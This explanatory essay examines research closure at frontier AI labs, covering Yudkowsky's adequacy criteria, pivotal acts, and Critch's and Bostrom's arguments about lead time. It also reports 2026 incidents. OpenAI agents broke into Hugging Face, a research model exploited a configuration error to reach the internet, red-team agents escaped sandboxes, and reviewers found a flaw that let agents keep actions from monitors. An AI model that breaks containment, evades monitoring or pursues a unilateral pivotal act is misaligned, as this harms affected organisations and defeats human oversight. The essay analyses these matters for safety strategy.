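# Research closure at frontier AI labs when no lab plans to end the race alone

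## What research closure is and why it was demanded

Research closure is an AI project's ability to keep its code, designs, ideas and lessons inside a trusted group instead of releasing them by default. Release has long been the default because machine learning grew up as an academic field, where researchers make their names with papers and public code. Companies that wanted to hire those researchers generally let them keep publishing. In 2018, OpenAI still listed publishing most of its research as one of the public goods it provided.

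People who demanded closure expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms humans at most valuable work, to be dangerous unless its builders first solved alignment, the problem of getting such a system to do what they intend. They pictured one careful project getting well ahead of the rest, using its lead to make its system safe, and then using that system to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. Publishing its research would help the others catch up. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other frontier companies in 2026 have announced no plan that ends with one project stopping the others, and it is unclear how much of the demand still applies to them.

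### Yudkowsky's list and the levels of closure

Eliezer Yudkowsky defined research closure in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. He wrote the document in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked him what a "good project" would look like. His standing complaint was that nobody could join one because none existed. MIRI did not release the text until May 2022. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the comments that colleagues had wanted to release it for years but had never managed a revision they liked, so they settled for the original with reminders of its age throughout.

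Yudkowsky defined closure as an organisation's ability to keep intellectual property within a trustworthy section of a project and "prevent its release by sheer default". His other five traits are a trustworthy chain of command; security strong enough to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing the code; a credible commitment to the common good; an "alignment mindset", meaning that someone with technical control can devise new safety measures and works among colleagues who expect the task to be terribly hard; and enough money, talent, computing power and closed insights to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious competitors.

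He graded each trait by levels. The three for closure describe the attitudes of staff far more than any rule or procedure.

At the token level of research closure, everyone knows that some colleagues want to keep code, architecture and certain ideas from outsiders, and even those who disagree put up with it. Nobody is supposed to press a researcher to publish a discovery that would obviously strengthen AI systems, but somebody always objects that another group will publish much the same result in six months and that it's a little arrogant to think otherwise. The researcher can still withhold the result, but doing so takes a moderate personal sacrifice.

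The improving level requires a group within the project that understands why some code and lessons must be kept from the wider field. The leadership approves a closed silo for this group. Colleagues accept that its members will be conservative about what might advance capabilities, and do not dismiss the concern as boasting or an excuse to avoid writing papers.

Adequate closure requires everyone on the project to understand and agree with the policy, and the project to silo information from members who don't need it. Yudkowsky named an "excellent" level for security but not for closure.

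On this scale, a lab's publication policy is weak evidence of how closed it is. A company can forbid its researchers to publish and still be at the token level if most of them see the ban as a commercial nuisance and talk freely to friends at other companies.

### Theft, weights and trade secrets

Operational security, or opsec, guards against outsiders who take things, whereas closure concerns what insiders choose to let out. Yudkowsky gave opsec its own scale, which starts with keeping strangers from wandering through the building. Higher levels add encryption and non-disclosure agreements. At the adequate level, a major government could not silently steal the code without a nonroutine effort. Staff would pass screening like that used for government security clearances, and the code would run in a guarded server room with no network connection. Opsec and closure can vary independently,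 so a lab that publishes nothing could still lose its files to any competent intruder. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because Yudkowsky's scale counts non-disclosure agreements and employee screening as opsec even though both act on insiders.

Withholding a model's weights is narrower than research closure. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. A lab can keep them private and still publish how it produced them. In 2019, OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 in a paper but held back the weights of the full version for some months. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls the worry behind that delay misplaced. Yudkowsky thought the ideas themselves were dangerous. He expected that if the key ideas and architectural lessons leaked from a project that would otherwise have built an alignable AGI,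 others would need only a tenth of the labour to build one that nobody could align, though he offered no calculation for that figure.

Ordinary trade secrecy looks like closure from outside, but it has a different purpose. A company keeps a trade secret because secrecy is profitable, and may sell, license or publish it once that becomes more profitable. Closure withholds information that would help others build dangerous AI sooner. A method for detecting deception in a model could be a valuable trade secret, but closure gives no reason to hide it unless it also makes models more capable. The owner of a trade secret is also free to give it away, whereas Yudkowsky wanted closure to bind even the owner. He thought that under an adequate chain of command, the board would not object if the technical leaders kept the means to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to open-source the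 AI.

A researcher who changes employers can break closure without stealing anything. Suppose she spends two years at one lab learning which training methods fail at large scale, then joins a rival. She copies no files and keeps to her non-disclosure agreement as she understands it, but she cannot unlearn what she knows, so she steers her new colleagues away from the methods that failed. No one has breached the old lab's security or taken its weights, and a court might well find no misuse of a trade secret, but the rival has still saved a good part of two years' work. Silos reduce the damage by limiting what each researcher knows, but they do not prevent it.

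The frontier companies recruit from the same pool. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that if he had a great deal of money and wanted to turn OpenAI into a serious contender, he would probably start by founding a separate organisation with those of its researchers who could pass screening. Their departure would have ended whatever closure OpenAI had.

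### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky expected that a careful project would have an AGI for at least a year before it could align the system well enough to carry out a "minimal act", one ensuring that nobody else would destroy the world shortly afterwards. He considered closure and opsec adequate if they could last through that year. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, choose capability over transparency wherever the two conflicted, run the system at full power and cause the catastrophe immediately. He therefore thought a leak to the wider world would automatically lead to disaster. He thought a leak to several governments or espionage groups would be hardly better, because at least one of them would fail to work through the alignment argument for itself and each would fear the others.

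Writers on the subject call such an action a pivotal act, meaning a single large action in which one project uses its own advanced AI to stop all others from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's best-known example, from a 2022 essay, is burning all GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI systems. He argued in the same essay that no mild version exists, because an AI able to prevent every other AGI would be too powerful to be safe through weakness alone. A single action would also not be enough. In the 2017 document, Yudkowsky expected the operators of the first AGI to keep monitoring other projects so closely that they would in effect hold a veto over every use of comparable systems.

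A 2017 MIRI strategy summary, which Bensinger quoted in the comments on Yudkowsky's list, shows how closure fits into MIRI's larger plan. MIRI reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would need a stable period in which to decide what it wanted, and before that an end to the "acute risk period" in which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. Ending that period would take some powerful technology, most likely one developed with the help of an AGI restricted to particular tasks. To build such an AGI safely, with no more capability than the tasks required, a project would need a detailed understanding of its own system, closure, security and the other traits, and a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI called this its mainline scenario for success and believed that no existing project met the conditions.

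Closure thus protected a lead, which allowed for safety work that made it possible to end the race. Without that last step, the lead needs another justification.

### Critch's objections and his alternative

Andrew Critch (2022), also an AI safety researcher, argued against the plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* by asking how it would affect an institution that intended to carry it out. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects continued after the first group built a safe AGI, one of them would eventually build an unsafe one. But he denied that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware.

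Critch's first worry was staffing. A lab that plans to shut down its rivals by force (he had in mind hacking, tiny robots that wreck chips, media campaigns and threats) has to hire people who can live with an adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will then avoid working with it. As the lab grows and staff turn over, the sense of "us" weakens, and colleagues begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If the team ever holds a decisive technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can react. Critch also expected competitors to learn of the plan, partly through staff turnover. They would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and so race harder and take more risks.

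Critch predicted that the outlook shared by a project's members decays as the project grows. He did not frame this in terms of closure, but adequate closure depends on every member sharing that kind of outlook. If he is right, a project big enough to compete at the frontier will have trouble staying closed enough to carry out the plan that closure was meant to serve.

Instead of the plan, Critch proposed that AGI companies persuade outsiders to support regulation. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, he argued. It can show them to neutral, influential people who had not believed them possible, and those people can help bring in regulation. He agreed that humanity should have a way to disable runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he wanted someone other than the AGI developers to build it.

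Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch named the alternative a "pivotal process". His example was a far more secure internet, fitted with a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed the whole scheme, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. He didn't predict that the process would succeed, but he thought it would be safer than the act, because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier, because it alarms fewer people and no lab has to staff itself with people willing to break into others' property.

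Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the second post that the example sounded gentler only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any such scheme is.

A commenter on Critch's first post explained the dispute better, suggesting that people who favour pivotal acts commit no fallacy but are simply much more pessimistic about gathering evidence and convincing global institutions to act on it. Events in 2026 give some support to each side. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed in April that its unreleased model Mythos could find and exploit flaws that had gone undetected in common software for nearly two decades, and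 the news led the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. That is close to the mechanism Critch described, but the government took charge of access without slowing the race. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when the head of Anthropic called for slower progress in September, President Trump refused.

### Whether any lab plans to end the race alone

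Critch wrote in both posts that successful labs did not seem to hold the pivotal-act view, and in the first he named OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He based this on his own conversations with such groups. In the second post he qualified the claim, writing that no successful lab was oriented towards a pivotal act, "at least not all on their own". The companies' own documents are better evidence than one well-placed observer's impression from 2022, and OpenAI's cover the longest period.

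In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, but expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

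OpenAI planned to end one rivalry by conceding it. It did not propose to stop anyone else, and it would judge for itself which projects were value-aligned. Still, the promise would have produced something like the world the demand for closure assumed, with one cautious project in the lead and a former rival's staff supporting it. It would also have tested that project's closure. Yudkowsky held that when a project with adequate closure joins one at the improving level, the result is a closed silo inside an open organisation.

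OpenAI's new statement of principles, issued on 26 April 2026, omits the promise to stop and assist. Altman, who signed the text, wrote that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power in the hands of the few. He expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to sufficiently solve serious safety problems before going further. He also reserved the right to revise these positions. The principles contain nothing on whether OpenAI will publish its research.

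Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported the change as the end of OpenAI's commitment to step aside. That may slightly overstate it, since the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact. That same month, however, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that names the five new principles, rather than the Charter, as what shapes how it builds AI. OpenAI has neither repeated the old promise nor openly withdrawn it.

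Anthropic has come closest to an outright denial. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that his company's "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic is supposed to influence the industry by example. It publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract staff whom rivals would like to hire. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wanted it to go more slowly. He had proposed three steps to slow it two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an arrangement with authoritarian states.

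The heads of the other large developers answered more briefly. Alberto reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI all expressed support. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither his reply nor Altman's fully endorsed the plan. Earlier, by the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged Washington to back an international framework capable of slowing development. Axios counted signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, though an employee's signature does not commit the employer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that even if companies were willing, antitrust rules might forbid the kind of coordinated pause that Anthropic had raised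 in June.

These statements establish less than they seem to. The petitioners wrote that competitive pressure keeps any single lab from slowing down, but that describes a lab with close rivals, and the same lab might act differently with a two-year lead. A lab that intended a pivotal act would also probably keep quiet about it, since Critch argues that an announcement would terrify its competitors. Altman acknowledged the temptation in a blog post that Desmarais quotes. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

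Some close observers do not believe in the companies' restraint. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also run its race to the top, and that Amodei admits it. Amodei concedes only that his approach works better for the company in front and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. An agreed speed limit would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, and Amodei himself presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving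 up commercial advantage or the American lead.

All this is good evidence that labs want to be ahead, but poor evidence that any of them means to use its lead to shut the others down, which would require different preparations.

The case is stronger for countries. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) urged the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in frontier capabilities, by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic expected a computing advantage to compound, because more computing power helps researchers find better algorithms and stronger models help to build their successors. It argued that with this lead, democracies could set the rules for AI and would negotiate with China on safety from a position of strength. It described the competition as an "ongoing contest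 for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won. A pivotal act would be such a finish line, so even this argument for a long lead does not extend to a pivotal act.

American officials have spoken as though the AI race has a finish line. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Axios reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. The government has also begun to treat frontier models as national assets. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. It also describes a Commerce Department order that the company cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.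 Hacking into competitors' systems was the first method on Critch's list, though nothing in these reports suggests the operations targeted foreign AI projects.

If a government took over a lab's lead in order to end the race, the old case for closure would apply again, with a different trusted group. In 2017, Yudkowsky considered a version of this, a single global Manhattan Project with far more computing power than anyone else and some way to keep rivals from arising. He classed it as "unrealistic" and advised against attempting it, because he saw no way to give the project trustworthy leadership and expected the attempt to create another dangerous competitor.

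## What a lead buys, with and without a plan to end the race

Yudkowsky never set out the case for closure as a formal argument. Most of it is in the "Further Remarks" that end the 2017 document, and the rest is in his list of traits. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. For at least a year, the leading project has an AGI that it cannot yet align well enough for the minimal act.
2. Throughout that year, anyone who holds the code can strip out the safety measures, run the system at full power and cause the catastrophe.
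3. A rival who obtains only the key ideas can build an unalignable system with about a tenth of the labour.
4. Once several organisations have the code, at least one of them is very likely to use it carelessly.
5. A project that starts far enough ahead and lets nothing out can finish its alignment work before a careless rival catches up.
6. The project then carries out the act and stops every rival.

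The year and the tenth are both guesses. Yudkowsky presented the year as part of the scenario he thought most likely. The tenth is the share of the labour that the rival would still need, and he wrote only that the rival would need "a shorter timeframe". If time shrank in proportion to labour, a leak would cut a two-year lead to about ten weeks.

A lead shrinks even when nothing leaks. Yudkowsky thought that alignment severely limits how a project can design its system, and that the project would often have to give up capability to keep the system transparent. A careless rival works without these limits and gains ground for as long as the safety work lasts. He therefore thought the challenge was unwinnable unless some project had a reasonably long lead.

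If the leader plans to stop all rivals, the value of closure depends almost entirely on whether it gives the leader enough time to act first. In a hypothetical case, the leader needs 12 months of alignment work before it can act, and a careless rival is nine months behind. The rival finishes first and everyone loses. If tighter closure extends the lead to 15 months, the leader acts with three months to spare and the rival never builds its system. Another six months of lead would add little except a margin for error.

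### The same lead without the last step

A lab that does not intend to stop its rivals can still accept every item on the list except the last. The code would be just as dangerous in the wrong hands, and the ideas just as useful to a rival. But in the example, closure only delays the first unsafe system built by a rival, from month nine to month 15.

Under the 2017 plan, a lab had to keep its research secret only until it acted to end the race. A lab that plans no such act would have to keep its ideas from careless developers for as long as there are careless developers, even though its own researchers change jobs and can take the ideas with them. A common objection to closure is that another group will publish the same result in six months. This was a weak objection to the 2017 plan, because six months was half the time the plan required. It is much stronger against a lab that does not plan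 to stop anyone, since six months may be all that the lab gains from secrecy.

"Aligned well enough" must also mean something different for the frontier companies. The 2017 project was to build the least capable AGI that could do the job and limit it to the least dangerous thinking the job required, whereas these companies sell general-purpose systems to the public. Yudkowsky's one-year figure was a minimum for the narrow system, and he gave no figure for a general one. The only longer period he gave for alignment work was the ten or more extra years that his "unrealistic" global project could spend on it because it would have no competitors.

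Yudkowsky thought the leader's safe system could not protect everyone from the unsafe ones that follow. He expected the first aligned AGI to be so constrained to keep it transparent that it could not withstand an attack by a true superintelligence. Its operators would still have to watch other projects and veto the dangerous ones, which is the step the labs have left out. Someone who expects defence to be easier can be more optimistic about finishing first, but on that view the tight secrecy of 2017 is also less necessary.

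Delay is still valuable because people live through the extra months, governments may legislate in them, and researchers elsewhere may solve problems that the rival would otherwise have ignored. But its value depends on what others do with the time, and a thoroughly closed lab shares little they can use. If the lab spends its lead on safety research and keeps the results secret, its rivals reach the same dangerous point later and no better prepared, unless they have found the same methods themselves.

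### Pausing and accepting a slower system

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether AI developers should publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and gave a different reason to want a lead. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. A developer in such a tight race loses two options that a clear leader would have.

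A lab that loses its lead can no longer pause to work on safety. Part of the method for controlling an advanced AI might depend on the details of the particular system, so that nobody can invent or install it until the rest of the system is nearly finished. Bostrom supposed that designing, building and testing this part takes six months after everything else works. A team with a year's lead can do that work and still be in front, but a team with only a month's lead may be overtaken by someone less careful.

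He added that if enough developers are close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each of three rivals had a one-in-five chance of going ahead (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would is about 49%. With ten rivals, it is about 89%. A larger group also finds it harder to agree that nobody will go ahead.

In a close race, a developer also loses the option of using a safer but weaker system, because it would lose the lead if it alone accepted the weaker performance. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large enough lead could use the slow system for a while and look for a control method that doesn't slow the AI down.

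By a rough estimate, a lab would need a lead of slightly more than two years to cover a hundredfold penalty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, supposes in an illustrative footnote that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At that rate, a rival would gain a factor of 81 in two years. The estimate crudely treats a system's speed and the computing power used to train it as interchangeable, but it suggests that Bostrom's second example requires about four times the lead of his first.

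Bostrom also considered a permanent performance penalty for safety. The leader could then use the slow, safe system only until its lead ran out. In that time it would have to help bring about enough global coordination to keep the faster, unsafe systems from ever being launched, or at least from winning. This coordination might take the form of what he called a singleton, a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton need not be a lab or a tyranny, and a treaty organisation with real powers might qualify. But it would end the race, as a pivotal act was supposed to do. If safety permanently reduces performance, Bostrom's argument therefore depends on somebody ending the race, whether by agreement or by force.

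The case for a temporary pause does not depend on a plan to end the race, and it is the part of the lead-time argument that best fits the labs of 2026. The pause still has demanding conditions. The leader's lead over the least careful rival within reach has to be longer than the control work takes. The leader also has to know that it is ahead, and to use the lead for control work when it could use the same months to widen the lead. Even then, its rivals reach the same point after the pause. Bostrom worried that a developer who gave up the lead might also give up its influence over what happened next, which suggests that he expected the leader's system to matter far more than those built later. If several labs run systems of similar strength, having one safe system among them helps much less.

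He also thought a long lead could do harm. It makes one developer more likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and developers have less reason to put speed before safety when they expect to share in those benefits even if they lose. On balance, he still thought that losing the option to slow down was an important argument against full openness about code and science.

### Three labs and one safety technique

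A small calculation shows how much depends on the last step. All the numbers in it are invented. Three labs each build a dangerous system. Each has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe if it works without a certain safety technique and a 2% risk if it uses the technique. Lab A discovers the technique first. If the labs' failures are independent, the total risk is 1 minus the product of the three chances that nothing goes wrong:

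total risk = 1 − (1 − risk of A) × (1 − risk of B) × (1 − risk of C)

| What happens | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the technique | 10% | 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
| A uses it and ends the race | 2% | none | none | 2% |
| A uses it and withholds it; the race goes on | 2% | 10% | 10% | 20.6% |
| A shares it, but only B adopts it | 2% | 2% | 10% | 13.6% |
| A shares it and both rivals adopt it | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5.9% |

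If Lab A can end the race, keeping the technique to itself does no harm, because nobody else will ever need it. If the race goes on, withholding the technique leaves the total risk at 20.6%, while sharing it would bring the total down to 5.9%, so secrecy accounts for most of the remaining danger.

Lab A cannot make up the difference by being more careful. Even if it used a long lead to remove its own risk completely, the total would still be 19%, because Labs B and C carry 10% each. In this example, Bostrom's pause helps by letting Lab A cut its risk from 10% to 2%, but that lowers the total only from 27.1% to 20.6%, because most of the possible reduction would have to come from the other two labs.

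A lab might keep the technique secret because it hopes, but isn't sure, that it can end the race. The total is then 2% if the lab succeeds and 20.6% if it fails. On these numbers, secrecy beats sharing only if the chance of success is above roughly 79%. This calculation is biased toward secrecy because it assumes that the attempt to end the race carries no risk of its own and that sharing the technique would ruin the lab's chances of making that attempt.

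Sharing might make the race tighter. Lab A gives up an advantage, its rivals save the time they would have needed to find the technique, and all three may then hurry. This haste would cancel the benefit of sharing only if it raised each lab's risk with the technique from 2% to about 7.4%, which would undo about two thirds of the technique's reduction in risk and bring the total back to 20.6%. With five labs, the break-even point is higher, at about 8.5%, because withholding the technique would leave four labs without it instead of two.

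Keeping a capability insight secret has a different effect. Suppose Lab A also knows a trick that makes training much cheaper, and publishing it would bring a fourth lab with a 10% risk into the race. If the safety technique is still secret, publishing the trick raises the total risk from 20.6% to 28.6%. Keeping the trick secret avoids that increase for as long as the fourth lab stays out, whether or not Lab A plans to stop anyone.

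The example leaves out several things that could change its answer. Labs that rely on the same technique may share its flaws, so their failures would not be independent. Publishing a safety technique may also reveal something about capabilities. A rival may adopt the technique but use it improperly, which is why the table has a row for partial adoption. The formula also leaves out time. If withholding the technique only delays a rival's system, the rival's 10% risk comes later but stays the same size, unless somebody uses the delay to reduce it.

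### How long leads last in practice

In his summary, Yudkowsky asked for a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors, which is longer than any lab now seems to have. When he graded resources by level, he rated a project only "improving" if it could reach an unusual goal a year before the general field. An adequate project would be two years ahead of everyone, and competitors would not obviously be able to catch up even if they focused on it. In 2017 he named DeepMind as the obvious candidate, provided it closed more of its research.

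Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines many test results into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held first place for about twelve months. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks.

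On this measure, GPT-4's lead just about reached the lower of Yudkowsky's two figures, and no lead since has come close. The six months of control work in Bostrom's example would last nearly as long as four typical stays at the top. Covering a hundredfold handicap would take about two years, or roughly fifteen typical stays.

The leading companies' lead over everyone else is longer, but still less than a year. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month lag is probably the better figure for Yudkowsky's worry about a leak to the wider world, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove a model's safeguards and run it without permission. On this trend, if the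 leading companies all paused for six months and the open developers did not, the open models would catch up before the pause ended. That may be too pessimistic, since some open developers learn from the models that the leading companies release.

The argument is about how long the nearest rival would need to reach what the leader has now, and neither figure measures quite that. Epoch counts from a model's release, so a lab with a much stronger unreleased model may be further ahead than the index suggests, though its rivals may have unreleased models too. The seven weeks are a median for models, so a company that replaces its own leading model may shorten the figure even if no rival has caught up. An index of test scores could also miss the ability that matters most, such as doing AI research without human help. These uncertainties could perhaps mean that the lead is months rather than weeks,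 but a two-year lead would require a large hidden advantage at one company, and there is no public sign of one.

It is harder to work out how much closure contributes to these leads, because nobody can observe how long the leads of 2026 would have been if the labs had published everything, or nothing. Closure protects only the part of a lead that comes from ideas. A company that is ahead because it has more chips or data stays ahead after it publishes its algorithms, and secrecy cannot make up for a company's poor access to chips.

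Bostrom argues that ideas a lab publishes long before AI becomes dangerous will mostly have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little to make the race closer in its final stage. A lab could therefore start open and close later. But he also notes that keeping that option undermines one of the main attractions of openness, because a lab that can change its mind has not credibly committed to sharing the benefits.

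### Whether labs pause only when they are ahead

Bostrom's claim about pausing can be roughly tested, because one frontier company has written it into policy and at least two have since stopped part of their work.

Anthropic's early safety policies set out capability levels and the protections each would require, and committed the company to pausing, whatever its competitors did, if it could not keep risk acceptable (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that general promise. Anthropic reasoned that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one careful developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.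 Anthropic noted that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This rule is close to Bostrom's reasoning, including on when the leader may stop waiting.

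The rule would rarely apply given the leads Epoch has measured. "Significant" has no numerical definition in the rule, but a seven-week lead seems unlikely to qualify. The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. In February it meant a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, Anthropic had redefined it as either models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research.

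Closure at other labs makes the rule even harder to trigger. Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor is about to produce a comparable model, which it cannot get if a competitor hides its progress well. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know enough to tell which situation it is in. In a closed industry, a lab that has promised to slow down if it is far ahead could therefore fail to do so because it does not know that it is ahead.

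Anthropic also made a promise for the opposite case. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for that model's safety, it will match or exceed their level of protection and delay its own work until it does. Anthropic doesn't need a lead to keep this promise, but it does need good information about its competitors' safety measures, which labs would still have to share if they closed their research. If only one competitor adopts a better protection, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but not necessarily a delay.

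In April, after readers had questioned the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. In its July text, it went a little further and said it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases that its promises do not cover. Anthropic can therefore pause without a lead, but it has promised to do so only if its competitors are demonstrably careful. Bostrom expected careful developers to reason much like this.

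OpenAI's conduct is better evidence than a policy of what a company will do under pressure. It paused training twice in 2026, when it had close rivals. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents were found to have broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments.

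The agents found many ways out. OpenAI said in a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the agents had found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of its own services, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, posted on 23 October, describes the environment in which training resumed as an offline world with several layers of isolation.

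These pauses count against a strong reading of Bostrom, on which a developer in a close race cannot stop at all, because OpenAI stopped alone, without an agreement or anything like a year's lead. But they tell us little about the pause he had in mind. Eleven days is less than a quarter of a typical stay at the top of Epoch's index, and six months is 16 times as long. OpenAI was also solving a different problem. It was repairing the containment around its training, which it could do quickly with software patches and stricter network rules. Bostrom was thinking of a lab that lacks a method for controlling the finished system, and no lab can count on finding one in two weeks.

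OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop. A model that breaks into other organisations' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and regulation, and by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A company loses less by pausing when the pause protects the company itself than when it mainly protects others.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether close rivals made the pause shorter than it should have been. The day before OpenAI's post, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified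 the fixes.

Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei announced the pause in the essay where he named developers' willingness to hold a model back "when something looks wrong" as one of the things that decide whether people lose control of it. Anthropic had not publicly claimed a long lead, so its announcement too suggests that labs will slow down in a tight race.

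But holding back a release sacrifices less of a company's technical lead, which was Bostrom's concern, than halting development does. A company that keeps a finished model to itself gives up revenue, but it can go on training the next one and use the unreleased model to help. It may even gain some closure, because rivals cannot study or imitate a model they cannot use. If its competitors keep selling, it will lose customers well before it loses its technical lead, although with less revenue it will eventually be able to buy fewer chips.

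In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei claims that Anthropic has made such sacrifices before, giving up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, but adds that at other times it does not, and that it sometimes had less choice than it appears. The sacrifices Amodei describes also differ from a six-month pause, which would use up a lead in capability rather than a commercial one.

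Anthropic seems to regard the speed of research as a separate problem from the release of dangerous models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company wrote in a roadmap of 19 October that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. It plans to propose a policy framework for this by mid-January 2027.

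## Reasons for closure that do not depend on being ahead

A lab in third place has no lead to protect, but it may still want to withhold capability insights, which are knowledge mainly useful for making AI systems stronger or cheaper to build. Publishing them could speed up the whole field, help people who intend harm, or cost the lab money. Researchers who expect to publish may also avoid ideas they would be afraid to release.

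### Slowing the whole field

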